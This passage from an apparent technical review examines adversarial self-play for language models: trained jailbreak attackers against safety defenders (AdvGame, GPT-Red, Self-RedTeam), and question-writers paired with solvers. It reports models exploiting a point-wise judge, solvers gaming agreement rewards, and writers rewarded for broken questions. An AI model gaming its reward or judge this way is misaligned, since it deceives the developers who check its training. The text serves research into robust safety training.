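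Training may not converge to an equilibrium even when it is unique. The game in which one player chooses x to minimise xy and the other chooses y to maximise it also has exactly one equilibrium, but simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from it. AdvGame's idealised version is easier because the defender could converge first and the attacker could then adapt to it. Real training doesn't follow this order. The defender trains only on the current attacker's prompts, and learning to handle one prompt can change its replies to others. Meanwhile, the attacker trains against the current, imperfect defender.

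The proof also lets the defender's best reply depend on the original request, which the real defender never sees. Suppose the attacker can turn a harmful request and an innocent one into the same ambiguous prompt. The defender should then lean towards deflecting if most such prompts come from harmful requests, and towards complying if most come from innocent ones. The attacker controls that mix, so no single defender policy is best against every attacker. The swapped rewards encourage the attacker to find these ambiguous prompts.

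### Which parts of AdvGame mattered

The table shows the effect of changing one part of AdvGame at a time. The defender is Qwen2.5-7B, and the figures are again attack success in percent.

| Version | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.6 | 69.6 | 36.3 |
| Full method | 4.7 | 8.5 | 10.3 |
| Fixed attacker | 5.1 | 16.6 | 15.0 |
| Point-wise judge | 14.1 | 30.8 | 20.7 |
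| No moving average of weights | 19.9 | 49.5 | 25.0 |

The "fixed" attacker still learned to format its output correctly, but not to attack better. Training against it achieved 99% of the full method's improvement on HarmBench, 87% on WildJailbreak and 82% on DAN. Using the trained attacker helped most clearly on WildJailbreak, where attack success was about half as high as with the fixed one. But the way the judge scored replies and the moving average both mattered more.

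A point-wise judge scores each reply separately instead of comparing two side by side. In the run that used one, both models' rewards on validation requests looked better, but the finished defender was less safe. This suggests the models had learned to exploit the judge's scoring.

The moving average affects which weights generate the training text. AdvGame keeps a second copy of each model and updates it after every training step. With a decay rate of 0.95, the usual rule is

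new average = 0.95 × old average + 0.05 × current weights

The formula in the paper applies the 0.95 to the current weights, probably by mistake, since that would leave almost no averaging. The averaged attacker writes the prompts and the averaged defender writes the replies, while the judge's comparisons are used to update the current weights.

If one training step moves the weights sharply, the averaged copy at first moves only a twentieth as far, so each side's training data changes gradually. The averaged copy also damps quick swings more than slow ones. With this rule, it follows a swing that repeats every 10 steps at about 8% of its size, and one that repeats every 100 steps at about 63%.

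The moving average is thus better suited to removing noise than to stopping slow cycles. In the game xy, reacting to a lagging average of the opponent makes the spiral grow faster, because each player responds to the other's past position. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* suggests that without the average, the models overfit to recent changes. AdvGame also uses the averaged copies as its final models, so part of the improvement may come from smoothing the final weights.

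The moving average had the opposite effect on a version of AdvGame that used group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO generates several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. When the averaged copies generated the text, attack success rose from 14.9% to 33.6% on HarmBench and from 22.3% to 55.6% on WildJailbreak. GRPO seems to need text from the current model, whereas DPO can learn from pairs written by a somewhat different one. Developers should therefore test a moving average with their own training method before relying on it.

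### Later comparisons of frozen and learning probers

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) trained separate attackers and defenders with GRPO. They first trained the attacker alone against a frozen model, then alternated between the two, training each for ten steps while the other stayed fixed. All their runs were stable, whereas AdvGame's GRPO version had fluctuated badly. One difference is that Bullwinkel and colleagues normalised each part of the reward separately before combining them, so that no part dominated.

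Without the attacker's head start, almost every attack failed during training, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. This left the defender with little to learn from. Over three random seeds, average attack success on WildJailbreak was 21.8% with the head start (standard deviation 5.4 points) and 32.1% without it (16.9 points), so the size of the effect is uncertain. Training with a 14B attacker instead of a 7B one also lowered attack success on the same benchmark, from 31.7% to 21.2%, but the share of innocent requests the defender answered fell from 95.6% to 88.8%.

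AdvGame gives only one number for each version, so some of its 8-point gap on WildJailbreak between the fixed and trained attackers could be due to variation between seeds.

OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) tests freezing more directly, using attacks that try to make a model ignore its legitimate instructions. It compares defenders trained against three kinds of attacker: a frozen model that wrote attacks from a prompt, a frozen model that could also try its attacks on the defender and revise them, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and ended up most robust. Since the second frozen attacker could already adapt its attacks by trial and error, the result suggests that updating the attacker's weights adds a benefit beyond that adaptation.

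Wallace and colleagues also saved copies of the attacker and defender throughout the run and tested them against each other. Later attackers were almost always better at breaking every version of the defender, including early ones, so the attacker had not forgotten its old skills. When they trained only the attacker, it became good mainly at beating the defender it had trained with and was more likely to settle on a few tactics.

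A learning defender did not always prevent that narrowing. In preliminary runs with a single learning defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues, whose defender also kept learning, saw the same thing. Wallace and colleagues got better results by adding defenders with different strengths. In one demonstration, they trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, and many of its attacks worked on the defender they were written for but not on others. Several frozen opponents can therefore provide some of the variety that a single learning opponent may not.

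OpenAI's production system uses both training and freezing. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker, GPT-Red, at large scale against many defenders, including GPT-5.5 and earlier models, then added its attacks to GPT-5.6's training. GPT-Red apparently did not learn from GPT-5.6 during that process, so GPT-5.6 trained against a strong but fixed source of attacks. In a later exercise, GPT-Red could test and revise its attacks, but fewer than 4% succeeded against GPT-5.6. That is a strong result, but it doesn't show how GPT-5.6 would do against an attacker newly trained to break it.

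### Weighing shared and separate weights

Sharing weights takes less memory, because two separate networks need twice as much unless developers repeatedly move one of them out of graphics memory. Liu and colleagues found that self-play with shared weights needed no more graphics memory than training the defender alone. It did take longer on Llama-3.1-8B, at 2 hours 43 minutes compared with 1 hour 51 minutes, mostly because it had to generate the attacks. Their runs typically took two to four hours on four processors, while AdvGame, which uses separate weights, allowed its runs up to 48 hours on sixteen. AdvGame also used a larger judge and generated more text per request, so separate weights account for only part of that difference.

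Liu and colleagues also argue that a model can find its own blind spots when both roles start from the same network, whereas training against an outside attacker may make it resist only that attacker's style. The argument is reasonable, but the two roles could share a blind spot that neither would expose.

The main worry about sharing weights is that the roles interfere with each other. Training the defender to refuse harmful requests may teach the same network to refuse when its task is to write an attack. With Llama-3.1-8B, Self-RedTeam's attacker refused 25.3% of the time. That fell to 7.2% when training started from a version of Llama whose safety training had been removed. With the three Qwen models, the attacker refused about 0.1% of the time or less.

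Llama also refused to write attacks in the AdvGame experiments, where the attacker had its own weights, so sharing weights does not fully explain the refusals. Because the weights were separate, AdvGame could start the attacker from the version without safety training and leave the defender's starting point unchanged. With a shared network, the same fix would remove the defender's safety training too. Separate weights also make it easier to give the two sides different learning rates or to train against several defenders.

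A shared network also leaves users with a model that has practised writing attacks. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* argues that such a model is necessarily unsafe, since the right instructions could get it to write them again. Liu and colleagues recognise the risk and recommend instructions that block their attack prompts, classifiers that monitor the model in use, and restricted access to the weights. With separate networks, developers can release the defender without releasing the attacker.

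The benchmark results don't settle which arrangement trains a safer defender. On Qwen2.5-7B, AdvGame measured the success rate of attacks against a model trained with Self-RedTeam at 16.8% on HarmBench, 41.1% on WildJailbreak and 36.3% on DAN. For AdvGame's GRPO version, the one most like Self-RedTeam, the rates were 14.9%, 22.3% and 31.7%. That version differs mainly in having separate weights and swapped rewards, although its judge is different too. The full AdvGame method has much lower rates still, so much of its lead probably comes from comparing replies in pairs, DPO and the moving average.

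On Llama-3.1-8B, AdvGame did better than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak but worse on DAN, where attacks succeeded 42.0% of the time against AdvGame and 32.3% against Self-RedTeam. Both defenders also left more than a quarter of WildJailbreak's harmless requests unanswered. A fair test of weight sharing would compare shared and separate weights using the same rewards, judge, training method and compute, but none of these studies did that.

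### Whether the attacker is still useful afterwards

AdvGame's attacker was useful for testing other models after training, whereas Hubinger predicted that the prober in market making would be of little use by then because its objective is so unstable. With ten attempts at each request, AdvGame's attacker succeeded on 55.6% of a HarmBench test set against the original Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 45.0%, 48.8% and 61.6% for three established attack methods. Against the defender it had trained with, it succeeded on only 11.3%.

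These results are consistent because the defender had learned to resist this attacker, while models without that training still had the weaknesses the attacker exploits. But the original Qwen2.5-7B is an easy test of transfer because the defender started from that model. GPT-Red provides stronger evidence of transfer because it found more successful attacks than human testers in scenarios outside its training and manipulated an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office.

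Hubinger's reason for discarding the prober still applies to market making. A prober that can no longer change its partner's forecast might still change another model's, so it could be useful for finding weaknesses in that model. But its training rewarded it for changing forecasts in either direction, so people would have no reason to trust its arguments.

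## Admitting only valid probes

AdvGame's attacker rewrites a given request, so a judge can check that the new version keeps the original meaning. When a prober invents its own questions, a judge has no original to compare them with, and some of the questions may have no correct answer. Training with such a prober therefore requires a filter to keep invalid questions out of the data.

### Where the reference answer comes from

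In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained one network to both write and solve programming questions. The answer key comes from running each proposed program, as in the later experiments of Pu and colleagues. The solver predicts a program's output, finds an input that produces a given output, or writes a program that fits a set of examples.

Each program must run without errors, avoid certain packages that could harm the system, and give the same output when Python runs it a second time. The second run catches only some unpredictable programs. For example, a program that prints two words in random order would pass half the time.

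The solver earns a reward for a correct answer. The question-writer's reward is

0 if the solver's pass rate is 0 or 1, and otherwise 1 − pass rate

A proposal that fails the checks earns −1. This training raised a 7B coding model's average score on coding and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4.

Most questions have no program that can supply the answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, used a majority vote instead, with separate networks for the two roles. The solver answers each mathematics question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the reference. If p is the share of answers that match it, the question-writer's reward is

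1 − 2|p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for repetition. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. A question enters the training data only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the reference, and the solver is then rewarded for giving the majority answer.

R-Zero raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open-weight model, on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.1 over three rounds, but the score fell to 46.5 in the fourth. The questions had become harder and the majority vote less reliable. The share of correct reference answers, judged against GPT-4o's answers, fell from 79% in the first round to 69% and then 63%.

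### How a broken question earns a reward

Suppose R-Zero's question-writer generates a question about the final price of a 50-dollar item after a shop "raises the price by 20% and then lowers it by 20". The answer is 48 dollars if the second 20 is a percentage and 40 if it is a dollar amount. If six of the solver's answers are 48 and four are 40, the question-writer receives a reward of 0.8 and the question enters the training data. The solver then learns to prefer one reading of an ambiguous question. A clear question that the solver gets right nine times out of ten receives a reward of only 0.2, and the filter removes it.

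Absolute Zero's rule has a similar weakness. It gives no reward for a question the solver never gets right, but one lucky guess in eight attempts would raise the reward to 0.875.

In *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for five rounds and had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, check the validity of 200 questions from each round. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. Of the round-five questions that passed the agreement filter, only 27.6% were valid.

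Huang and colleagues expected their filter to improve quality, because very low agreement among answers often means that a question is ambiguous. Removing the filter lowered the model's average on general reasoning benchmarks from 31.2 to 26.7. But the filter also removes questions on which nearly all the answers agree, and many of those are presumably easy but valid. The remaining questions may therefore be better matched to the solver's level while including a larger share of broken ones.

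To test whether invalid questions harm training, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. Both versions shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one version and repaired in the other. The model averaged 49.9 on the mathematics benchmarks when trained on the repaired version and 46.5 when trained on the unrepaired one.

An obvious remedy is to check validity before difficulty counts. Lai, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning*, reward the question-writer with

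V × (1 − pass rate)

where V is 1 if a verifier accepts the question with its reference answer, and 0 if not. They tested this on integrals, where the question-writer supplies both the function and its integral, and a program checks the pair by differentiation. After three rounds, the solver's accuracy on competition problems had risen from 28.8% to 51.0%. R-Zero reached 30.5%, less than the 38.8% from ordinary reinforcement learning. But Lai and colleagues' question-writer also had example problems to build on, so the verifier may not explain the whole difference.

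### Seven combinations of reward and gate

Pu and colleagues varied the gate and the rewards separately in their output-prediction experiments, which used Qwen3-4B-Base. Their gate admitted a Python program only if it ran and gave the same output twice. With the gate off, every proposal the system could parse was eligible.

They repeated the experiment on a twin task in a tiny language with 15 operators and two whole-number variables. Every valid expression in it has exactly one whole-number value, and the model could not have seen the language before, so neither unpredictable outputs nor prior knowledge could explain a collapse.

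The solver's reward was based either on the true output or on agreement among its sixteen answers. The question-writer's reward was 1 minus the solver's pass rate, which was measured against either the true output or the output the question-writer had claimed.

| Gate | Question-writer's reward | Solver's reward | Python accuracy | Twin accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 0.14 | 0.53 |
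| On | True output | True output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | True output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | True output | True output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | True output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | True output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, the solver learned in every run with the gate on and collapsed in every run with the gate off, regardless of the rewards.

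One might expect bad questions to earn little reward and so have little influence. An agreement reward does the opposite. If the solver gives answer i with probability qᵢ, its average reward over sixteen attempts is

1/16 + (15/16) × Σ qᵢ²

If the solver answers a difficult but valid program correctly half the time, and its wrong answers rarely match, its average reward is about 0.30. If it answers "error" every time for a broken program, its reward is 1. Agreement is easiest on programs with no definite output, and because the same parameters handle every question, the habit of answering "error" can spread to valid programs. In both agreement runs without the gate, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy approached 1 within about 200 steps.

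Even with the gate, always giving the same answer still earns the maximum reward. The gate only seems to make training less likely to settle on this solution, perhaps because attempts to work out a definite output agree with each other most often when they are right.

The runs with a truth-based solver reward failed for a different reason. Their training data filled with programs whose output depended on details like the order in which Python stored a set of words, so the recorded output was partly arbitrary. This explains why the solver stopped learning, but not why it lost the 14% accuracy it started with. A single network played both roles, so training it to write questions may also have made it worse at answering them.

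### Why access to the truth can speed up the collapse

When the solver was rewarded for agreement and the gate was off, it collapsed sooner if the question-writer's reward used the true output. Pu and colleagues call this the Grounded Proposer Paradox. They attribute it to such a question-writer concentrating on clean, well-structured programs, where the solver's answers converge fastest. Because the solver's reward doesn't depend on whether those answers are correct, better-formed questions only help it reach a false consensus sooner.

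This explanation seems incomplete. With the gate on, every admitted program was clean, yet training with the same question-writer and solver rewards reached 67% accuracy. Clean programs alone therefore can't cause the collapse, and some interaction with the broken ones must matter. The difference in speed is also between two runs that both ended near zero.

### Does the gate matter more than the reward?

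Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that none of the rewards they tested is enough without one. The results from their twin task contradict the second conclusion as a general rule. With the gate off and a truth-based solver reward, accuracy was 0.50 and 0.58, close to the starting value of 0.53. Only the runs with an agreement reward collapsed.

They explain that the twin language itself serves as a filter because it cannot produce ambiguous outputs. That is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. Training needs questions with definite answers, which either a filter or the task itself can provide. When the task provides them, the choice of reward determines whether the solver collapses.

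The twin results are also weaker evidence that the solver learns with the gate on. Each score comes from 150 questions, so its standard error is about four percentage points. The falls to 0.38 and 0.18 are clear, but the rises to between 0.60 and 0.63 could be partly due to chance.

### How much leakage a run can stand

Pu and colleagues then admitted programs that failed the gate, each with probability ε, the leak rate. Both rewards in these runs were computed without the true output.

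At a leak rate of 5%, the gap between the solver's training reward and its true accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy on new output-prediction questions barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. It was still 0.651 at a leak rate of 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%. At 40%, a broader score that included other tasks was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313, so developers who watched only that score would have missed the collapse.

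A 5% leak is not necessarily safe. When Pu and colleagues trained with a strict gate for 150 steps and then allowed a 5% leak, accuracy at step 500 was 0.481, compared with 0.686 for the run that stayed strict. Oddly, the leak introduced later did more harm than one present from the start, but the difference may reflect variation between runs.

The leak rate is also not the share of bad questions in the training data. If a share f of proposals is invalid and the gate admits a share s of the valid ones, then

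invalid share of admitted questions = εf ÷ [εf + s(1 − f)]

In these experiments s was 1. If the gate admits 5% of invalid questions, they make up about 0.6% of all admitted questions when one proposal in ten is invalid, but 31% when nine in ten are. A gate that works well at first can therefore fail later if the question-writer starts proposing a larger share of invalid questions.

Pu and colleagues cite a proof by Rad and colleagues that, for fixed tasks, learning from a noisy checker makes a model worse only when the checker accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. By that standard, any leak rate below 100% should have been tolerable. The tolerable rate is lower when the question-writer keeps learning, because bad questions change the solver, and the changed solver affects which questions earn a reward.

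A strict gate does not ensure a steady supply of new questions. In the run with no leak, fewer than 1% of proposals entered the training data in the late stages. In a strict-gate run with truth-based rewards, the solver learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored questions, and stopped improving after about step 440. Loosening the gate did not help, because the share of eligible proposals stayed flat until the leak was large enough to cause a collapse. Pu and colleagues blame the requirement that questions match the solver's level, and suggest occasionally adding outside questions.

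### Scoring questions instead of rejecting them

A question can be valid and still teach nothing useful. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied this in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. Their solver tried to prove 3,323 fixed target theorems. For each unsolved target, a question-writer proposed a simpler, related theorem. A third model, the Guide, scored each proposal for its relevance to the target and for how cleanly it was stated. The question-writer's reward was

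solving reward × Guide's score

The solving reward was 0 if all eight of the solver's attempts failed or the theorem was among the easiest 30% in the batch. Otherwise it was 1 minus the pass rate. This reward was multiplied by the Guide's score, so a theorem of the right difficulty still received little reward if the Guide gave it a low score.

Without the Guide, the question-writer eventually produced more theorems that the solver could prove, but they helped it less with the targets. Over 80% of them had conclusions made of several statements joined by "or", compared with fewer than 10% of the targets, and the conclusions became nearly ten times as long. This decline happened even though Lean checked every proof perfectly.

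The Guide's measured benefit was modest. Bailey and colleagues fitted curves to estimate how many targets each method would eventually solve, and got 67.1% with the Guide and 65.5% without it. That 1.6-point gap is only slightly above the 1.1 points below which they treat differences with caution, but the version with the Guide was ahead throughout training. Showing the question-writer an unsolved target seems to have mattered more. With neither the targets nor the Guide, the invented theorems gave no improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning. Freezing the question-writer kept it from getting worse, but the solver soon mastered everything it wrote.

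The Guide lowers the question-writer's reward for a poor theorem but, unlike a gate, doesn't keep that theorem out of the solver's training. Developers could use both. During a long test run, Bailey and colleagues also had to read generated theorems and revise the Guide's instructions whenever they found a new flaw. They expect a Guide that never learns to be insufficient for the hardest problems.

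### Gates for questions that no program can check

Chen and colleagues rank the signals that can replace human judgment, from formal proof checkers (the strongest) to a model's assessment of its own work (the weakest). Where a program can't do all the checking, it can still do part of it. In *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about videos, a program checks that exactly one answer option is correct and that the question does not give it away. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes dropping questions on which a strong model does worse than a weak one, because the reference answer is then more likely to be wrong.

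No experiment has established what share of invalid questions is safe in general. Suppose developers want at most 5% of the accepted questions to be invalid, and their gate accepts 80% of valid questions. By the formula above, the gate could accept up to 14% of invalid questions if the question-writer were like R-Zero's in round one, when 76.5% of its questions were valid, but only 2.7% if it were like R-Zero's in round five.

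**Agreement among judges.** *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis* (2026) uses two models from different developers to check and score each question. If a question is admitted only when both judges accept it, and their mistakes are independent, each can miss 17% of invalid questions and the pair will miss only 2.7%. Each must also accept 89% of valid questions for the pair to accept 80%. But judges trained on similar data probably make some of the same mistakes. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, each can miss only about 5% of invalid questions for the pair to miss 2.7%. Independence is especially doubtful in *CasePlay* (2026), where the solver scores the quality of medical questions written for it.

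Li and colleagues trained their solver to reject invalid questions, using examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol. The solver votes nine times on each new question. If more than half the votes are "invalid", the question-writer loses reward and the question stays out of the data. Their full method also discourages repetition. After ten rounds, its solver averaged 51.9 on the mathematics benchmarks, while R-Zero had fallen to 34.6, below the untrained model's 46.2.

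In a test with one vote per question, the round-ten judge rejected 86% of invalid questions but accepted only about 60% of valid ones (inferred from its overall score). At those rates, 26% of the questions it admitted from R-Zero's round-five output would still be invalid. About 96% of the questions from Li and colleagues' own question-writer were valid by then, so only 1% of those admitted would be invalid. The judge therefore probably helped more by changing the question-writer's rewards than by filtering its output.

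**Faithfulness to a seed question.** If developers start with a valid question and a known answer, the gate only has to detect whether a rewrite changed the meaning. If one rewrite in five does, a gate that accepts 80% of the faithful rewrites can also accept 17% of the unfaithful ones and stay within the 5% limit. This approach works for disguised or reworded questions. *Self-Evolving Visual Questioner* (2026) also compares each rewritten question with its original, but requires the new one to be harder. The old answer may then no longer apply, so the gate must check the new answer too.

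People can't read every question, but they can check whether an automatic gate is working by reviewing a random sample of the questions it admits. If reviewers find no invalid questions in a sample of 59, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of admitted questions are invalid. Showing that fewer than 1% are invalid takes a sample of 299. These figures assume that reviewers catch every invalid question. If they miss 30% of them, showing that fewer than 5% are invalid takes about 85 questions. Developers need a new sample each round because the question-writer changes, which makes an earlier sample weak evidence about its new questions.

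## Keeping the probes varied

A gate that checks probes one at a time can admit a thousand valid questions that all test the same thing. Probers that maximise their reward tend to end up writing sets like this.

### Why a prober narrows

In the small game about percentages and leap days, the prober's expected reward was a weighted average of the answerer's error rates on each kind of question. While the answerer stays fixed, that average can't exceed the highest rate, so the prober does best by asking only the kind with that rate. If two kinds tie for the highest rate, mixing them earns no more than repeating one.

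Gradient updates also favour whatever worked first. Suppose a prober chooses between two kinds of probe, with shares p and 1 − p, and has one adjustable score for each. The gradient on each score has size

p(1 − p) × (difference in reward)

At an even split, the first factor is 0.25. Once 99% of the probes are of one kind, it is about 0.01, so the pull towards a better alternative is 25 times weaker. The prober learns only from probes it writes, and a batch of 50 would then have a 60% chance of containing no example of the alternative.

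The KL penalty discourages the adversary from narrowing its range of probes, but often only weakly. Several of the experiments below set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.01. At that value, the formula for the best policy under AdvGame's KL penalty implies that a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies a probe's odds by about 22,000. GRPO rescales rewards, so the factor would differ in practice.

### Mode collapse in image generators

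GAN researchers met this problem first and named it mode collapse, where a mode is a peak or cluster in the data. The generator is like the prober because it is rewarded for fooling another network. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) proves that the best generator for a fixed discriminator turns every random input into an output the discriminator rates most likely to be real. According to Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), complete collapse is rare but partial collapse is common. For example, a generator may produce many pictures of the same dog from different angles.

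Metz and colleagues (2016) provided the standard illustration, using real data from eight small Gaussian clusters evenly spaced around a ring. An ordinary generator put nearly all its points on one cluster, the discriminator learned to reject points there, and the generator moved to another. This continued around the ring without the generator ever covering all the clusters at once, so it was both collapsing onto single clusters and cycling between them.

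The order of moves helps explain why a generator can collapse onto a single output. If the discriminator responds to the generator, it can penalize a missing cluster. If the generator responds to the discriminator, a single output is a best response, as *Multi-Generator Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) points out. Alternating gradient steps don't enforce either order. Developers who want good worst-case performance should let the prober learn faster than the answerer, but a fast prober is the most likely to settle on a single attack, so this setup needs a separate source of variety.

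Metz and colleagues' remedy was unrolled training. Before each generator update, a copy of the discriminator takes K trial steps, and the generator then improves its score against the copy. With x for the generator's parameters and y for the discriminator's, the generator lowers

f(x, y_K), where y₀ = y and each later y = previous y + η × (slope of f in y)

If the generator puts all its points on one cluster, the copy of the discriminator learns to reject them before the generator benefits. With ten trial updates of the copy, the generator covered the whole ring. Using this method with a prober would require K trial updates of the answerer for every update of the prober. It would also reward probes that stay hard after the answerer has trained on them, including unanswerable questions.

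Minibatch discrimination, another remedy from 2016, tells the discriminator how close each image is to the others in its batch, so that it can treat similarity as evidence of a fake. *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), which proposed the method, notes that after a collapse, gradient descent can't separate identical outputs. Among later designs, *Multi-Generator Generative Adversarial Nets* uses several generators, and *microbatchGAN* (2020) uses several discriminators.

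The real images used to train a GAN provide a standard for how varied its outputs should be. A prober that invents questions has no such standard, so its developers must decide what counts as a different question.

### Counting kinds of probe

The effective number that Liu and colleagues computed for attack tactics works for any way of sorting probes into kinds, but the answer depends heavily on the sorting. Take ten invented probes:

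| Skill tested | Settings |
|---|---|
| Successive percentages | A coat's price, a salary, a town's population, a share price, a reservoir's level, and two questions about rent |
| Dates across a leap day | A library loan, a visa, a hospital stay |

A comparison of wording might group the two rent questions and treat the other eight as unique. The entropy and effective number are then

H = −0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 8 × 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 3.12

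effective number = 2^3.12 = 8.7

Sorting by skill gives

H = −0.7 log₂ 0.7 − 0.3 log₂ 0.3 = 0.88

effective number = 2^0.88 = 1.8

R-Zero clusters questions by BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, and penalises each question by its cluster's share of the batch. With the wording clusters above, the coat and visa questions would each get a penalty of 0.1. With skill clusters, the penalty would be 0.7 for the coat question and 0.3 for the visa question, and this difference would encourage the prober to write more leap-day questions.

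The same thing happens in real runs. Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol sort 200 of R-Zero's round-five training questions by mathematical task. Three tasks made up 59.5% of the sample, and clustering by BLEU had split the questions on the most common task into 22 clusters.

The Vendi score measures variety without sorting the probes into groups. A neural encoder rates the similarity of every pair of probes. The resulting table is divided by the number of probes, and the score applies the entropy formula to its eigenvalues. If the encoder gave 1 to pairs that test the same skill and 0 to all others, the ten probes would score 1.8 again. If it gave same-skill pairs only 0.5 because their settings differ, they would score 6.6. The score's reliability therefore depends on how well the encoder rates similarity between questions.

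### Repetition that R-Zero's penalty misses

*R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) identifies two ways R-Zero's questions can look varied when they aren't. First, the penalty compares a question only with others in its batch, so the question-writer can move from polynomials to geometry and return to polynomials in a later round without being penalized. Second, new wording can hide the same reasoning, as when a puzzle about chickens and rabbits becomes one about cars and wheels.

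In the R-Zero run, the repetition penalty fell while both kinds of repetition rose. GPT-4o compared new questions with the three most similar ones from earlier rounds, and the share judged equivalent to at least one of them rose from 71% to 84%.

Their first remedy, the memory-augmented penalty (MAP), stores earlier questions that passed the difficulty filter. Each new question then loses

0.5 × max(0, highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 × max(0, average similarity − 0.25)

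The first penalty term, based on a question's highest similarity to any stored question, discourages near-copies. The second, based on average similarity, discourages staying in a crowded area. A question with a highest similarity of 0.9 and an average of 0.35 loses 0.25 of its reward, which is half the maximum difficulty reward in this setup. The solver also gets 30% of its training questions from the memory, so that it keeps practising old skills while the writer moves on to new questions.

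Skill-aware measurement (SAM) changes how the penalties compute similarity. A 7B coding model translates each question into a short Python program with generic variable names, and an encoder compares the programs. The chicken and car puzzles should become nearly the same program. The method suits mathematics, but a question about medical ethics has no obvious translation into a program.

The table shows average scores on seven mathematics benchmarks.

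| Model | Before training | R-Zero, best round | R-Zero, round five | R-Diverse, round five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 52.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 56.5 |

On the smaller model, removing MAP lowered the final score to 49.6 and removing SAM lowered it to 50.5, so remembering past questions seems to have mattered somewhat more than measuring similarity by skill. The remedies reduced repetition, but 53% of R-Diverse's questions in the last round were still equivalent to earlier ones.

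An independent test found a much smaller advantage for R-Diverse. Li, Huang and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description and compared each method's best round out of five. On the 4B model, R-Diverse scored 49.8 and R-Zero scored 49.1. They were testing a competing method of their own, and their untrained model scored higher (46.2) than the one in the earlier results, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Still, R-Diverse's lead shrank from 3.5 points to 0.7, so it probably depends a good deal on implementation.

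### Blocking random words

In *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) restrict which tokens (words or pieces of words) the question-writer can use, instead of changing its reward. For each batch, they pick a random 15% or 25% of the vocabulary and set the probability of those tokens to zero, except for tokens needed for formatting. They do this both while training the writer and while generating questions for the solver.

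A writer that always asks for the "smallest" number "divisible" by something may lose "smallest" in one batch and "divisible" in the next. It can work around any missing word but can't rely on one fixed template. Because a blocked token has zero probability, a high reward can't bring it back within that batch.

Dineen and colleagues also tracked how the questions from R-Zero's writer become less varied without this restriction. Nearly all the change came between rounds one and two. The solver's average accuracy on the new questions rose from 0.50 to 0.86 with the 4B model and from 0.71 to 0.92 with the 8B model, and the Vendi score levelled off just as early. Self-BLEU, which measures how much wording the questions share, stayed flat throughout, so a developer who tracked only self-BLEU would have missed the collapse. Waiting until round three to add a remedy might have been too late.

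After five rounds, the solvers had these average scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Share of tokens blocked | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.3 | 39.4 |
| 15% | 39.3 | 41.1 |
| 25% | 36.5 | 43.8 |

The larger model gained 4.4 points, but about five sixths of that came from AMC and two years of AIME, which are competition exams with few questions. Blocking 25% hurt the smaller model. Two existing methods that slow the policy's loss of randomness reached 41.6 and 41.5 on the 8B model, so they achieved roughly half the gain without blocking any words. Sampling more randomly did not work, because at a temperature of 1.5 or above the writer couldn't fill a batch with valid questions and answers.

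To test the questions separately from the rest of the training loop, Dineen and colleagues took the final questions from the 8B runs, kept those whose answers GPT-5-mini confirmed, and trained a fresh 4B model on each set. The model averaged 41.3 with the dropout questions and 38.2 with the ordinary ones, so the dropout questions were evidently better training material, even with doubtful answers removed.

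It is less clear whether the questions generated with dropout tested more skills. The Vendi score was about 15 effective types higher with dropout, but with the 8B model the gap was only 2.8 among questions whose answers GPT-4.1-mini confirmed. Those sets were smaller, which also tends to lower the score.

### Rewarding neglected topics and unfamiliar questions

A map of topics gives the prober a more direct reason to explore. For Prism, the method in Mishra (2026), *Preventing Curriculum Collapse in Self-Evolving Reasoning Systems*, an encoder places about 12,500 existing mathematics problems in 128 clusters before training begins. During training, Prism assigns each new question to its nearest cluster and keeps a running count of visits, which carries over between rounds. The writer's reward is

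difficulty reward × [1 + 5 × exp(−visits to the cluster ÷ average visits)]

The bracketed term equals 6 for a cluster with no visits, 2.8 for one with the average number of visits, and 1.03 for one with five times the average.

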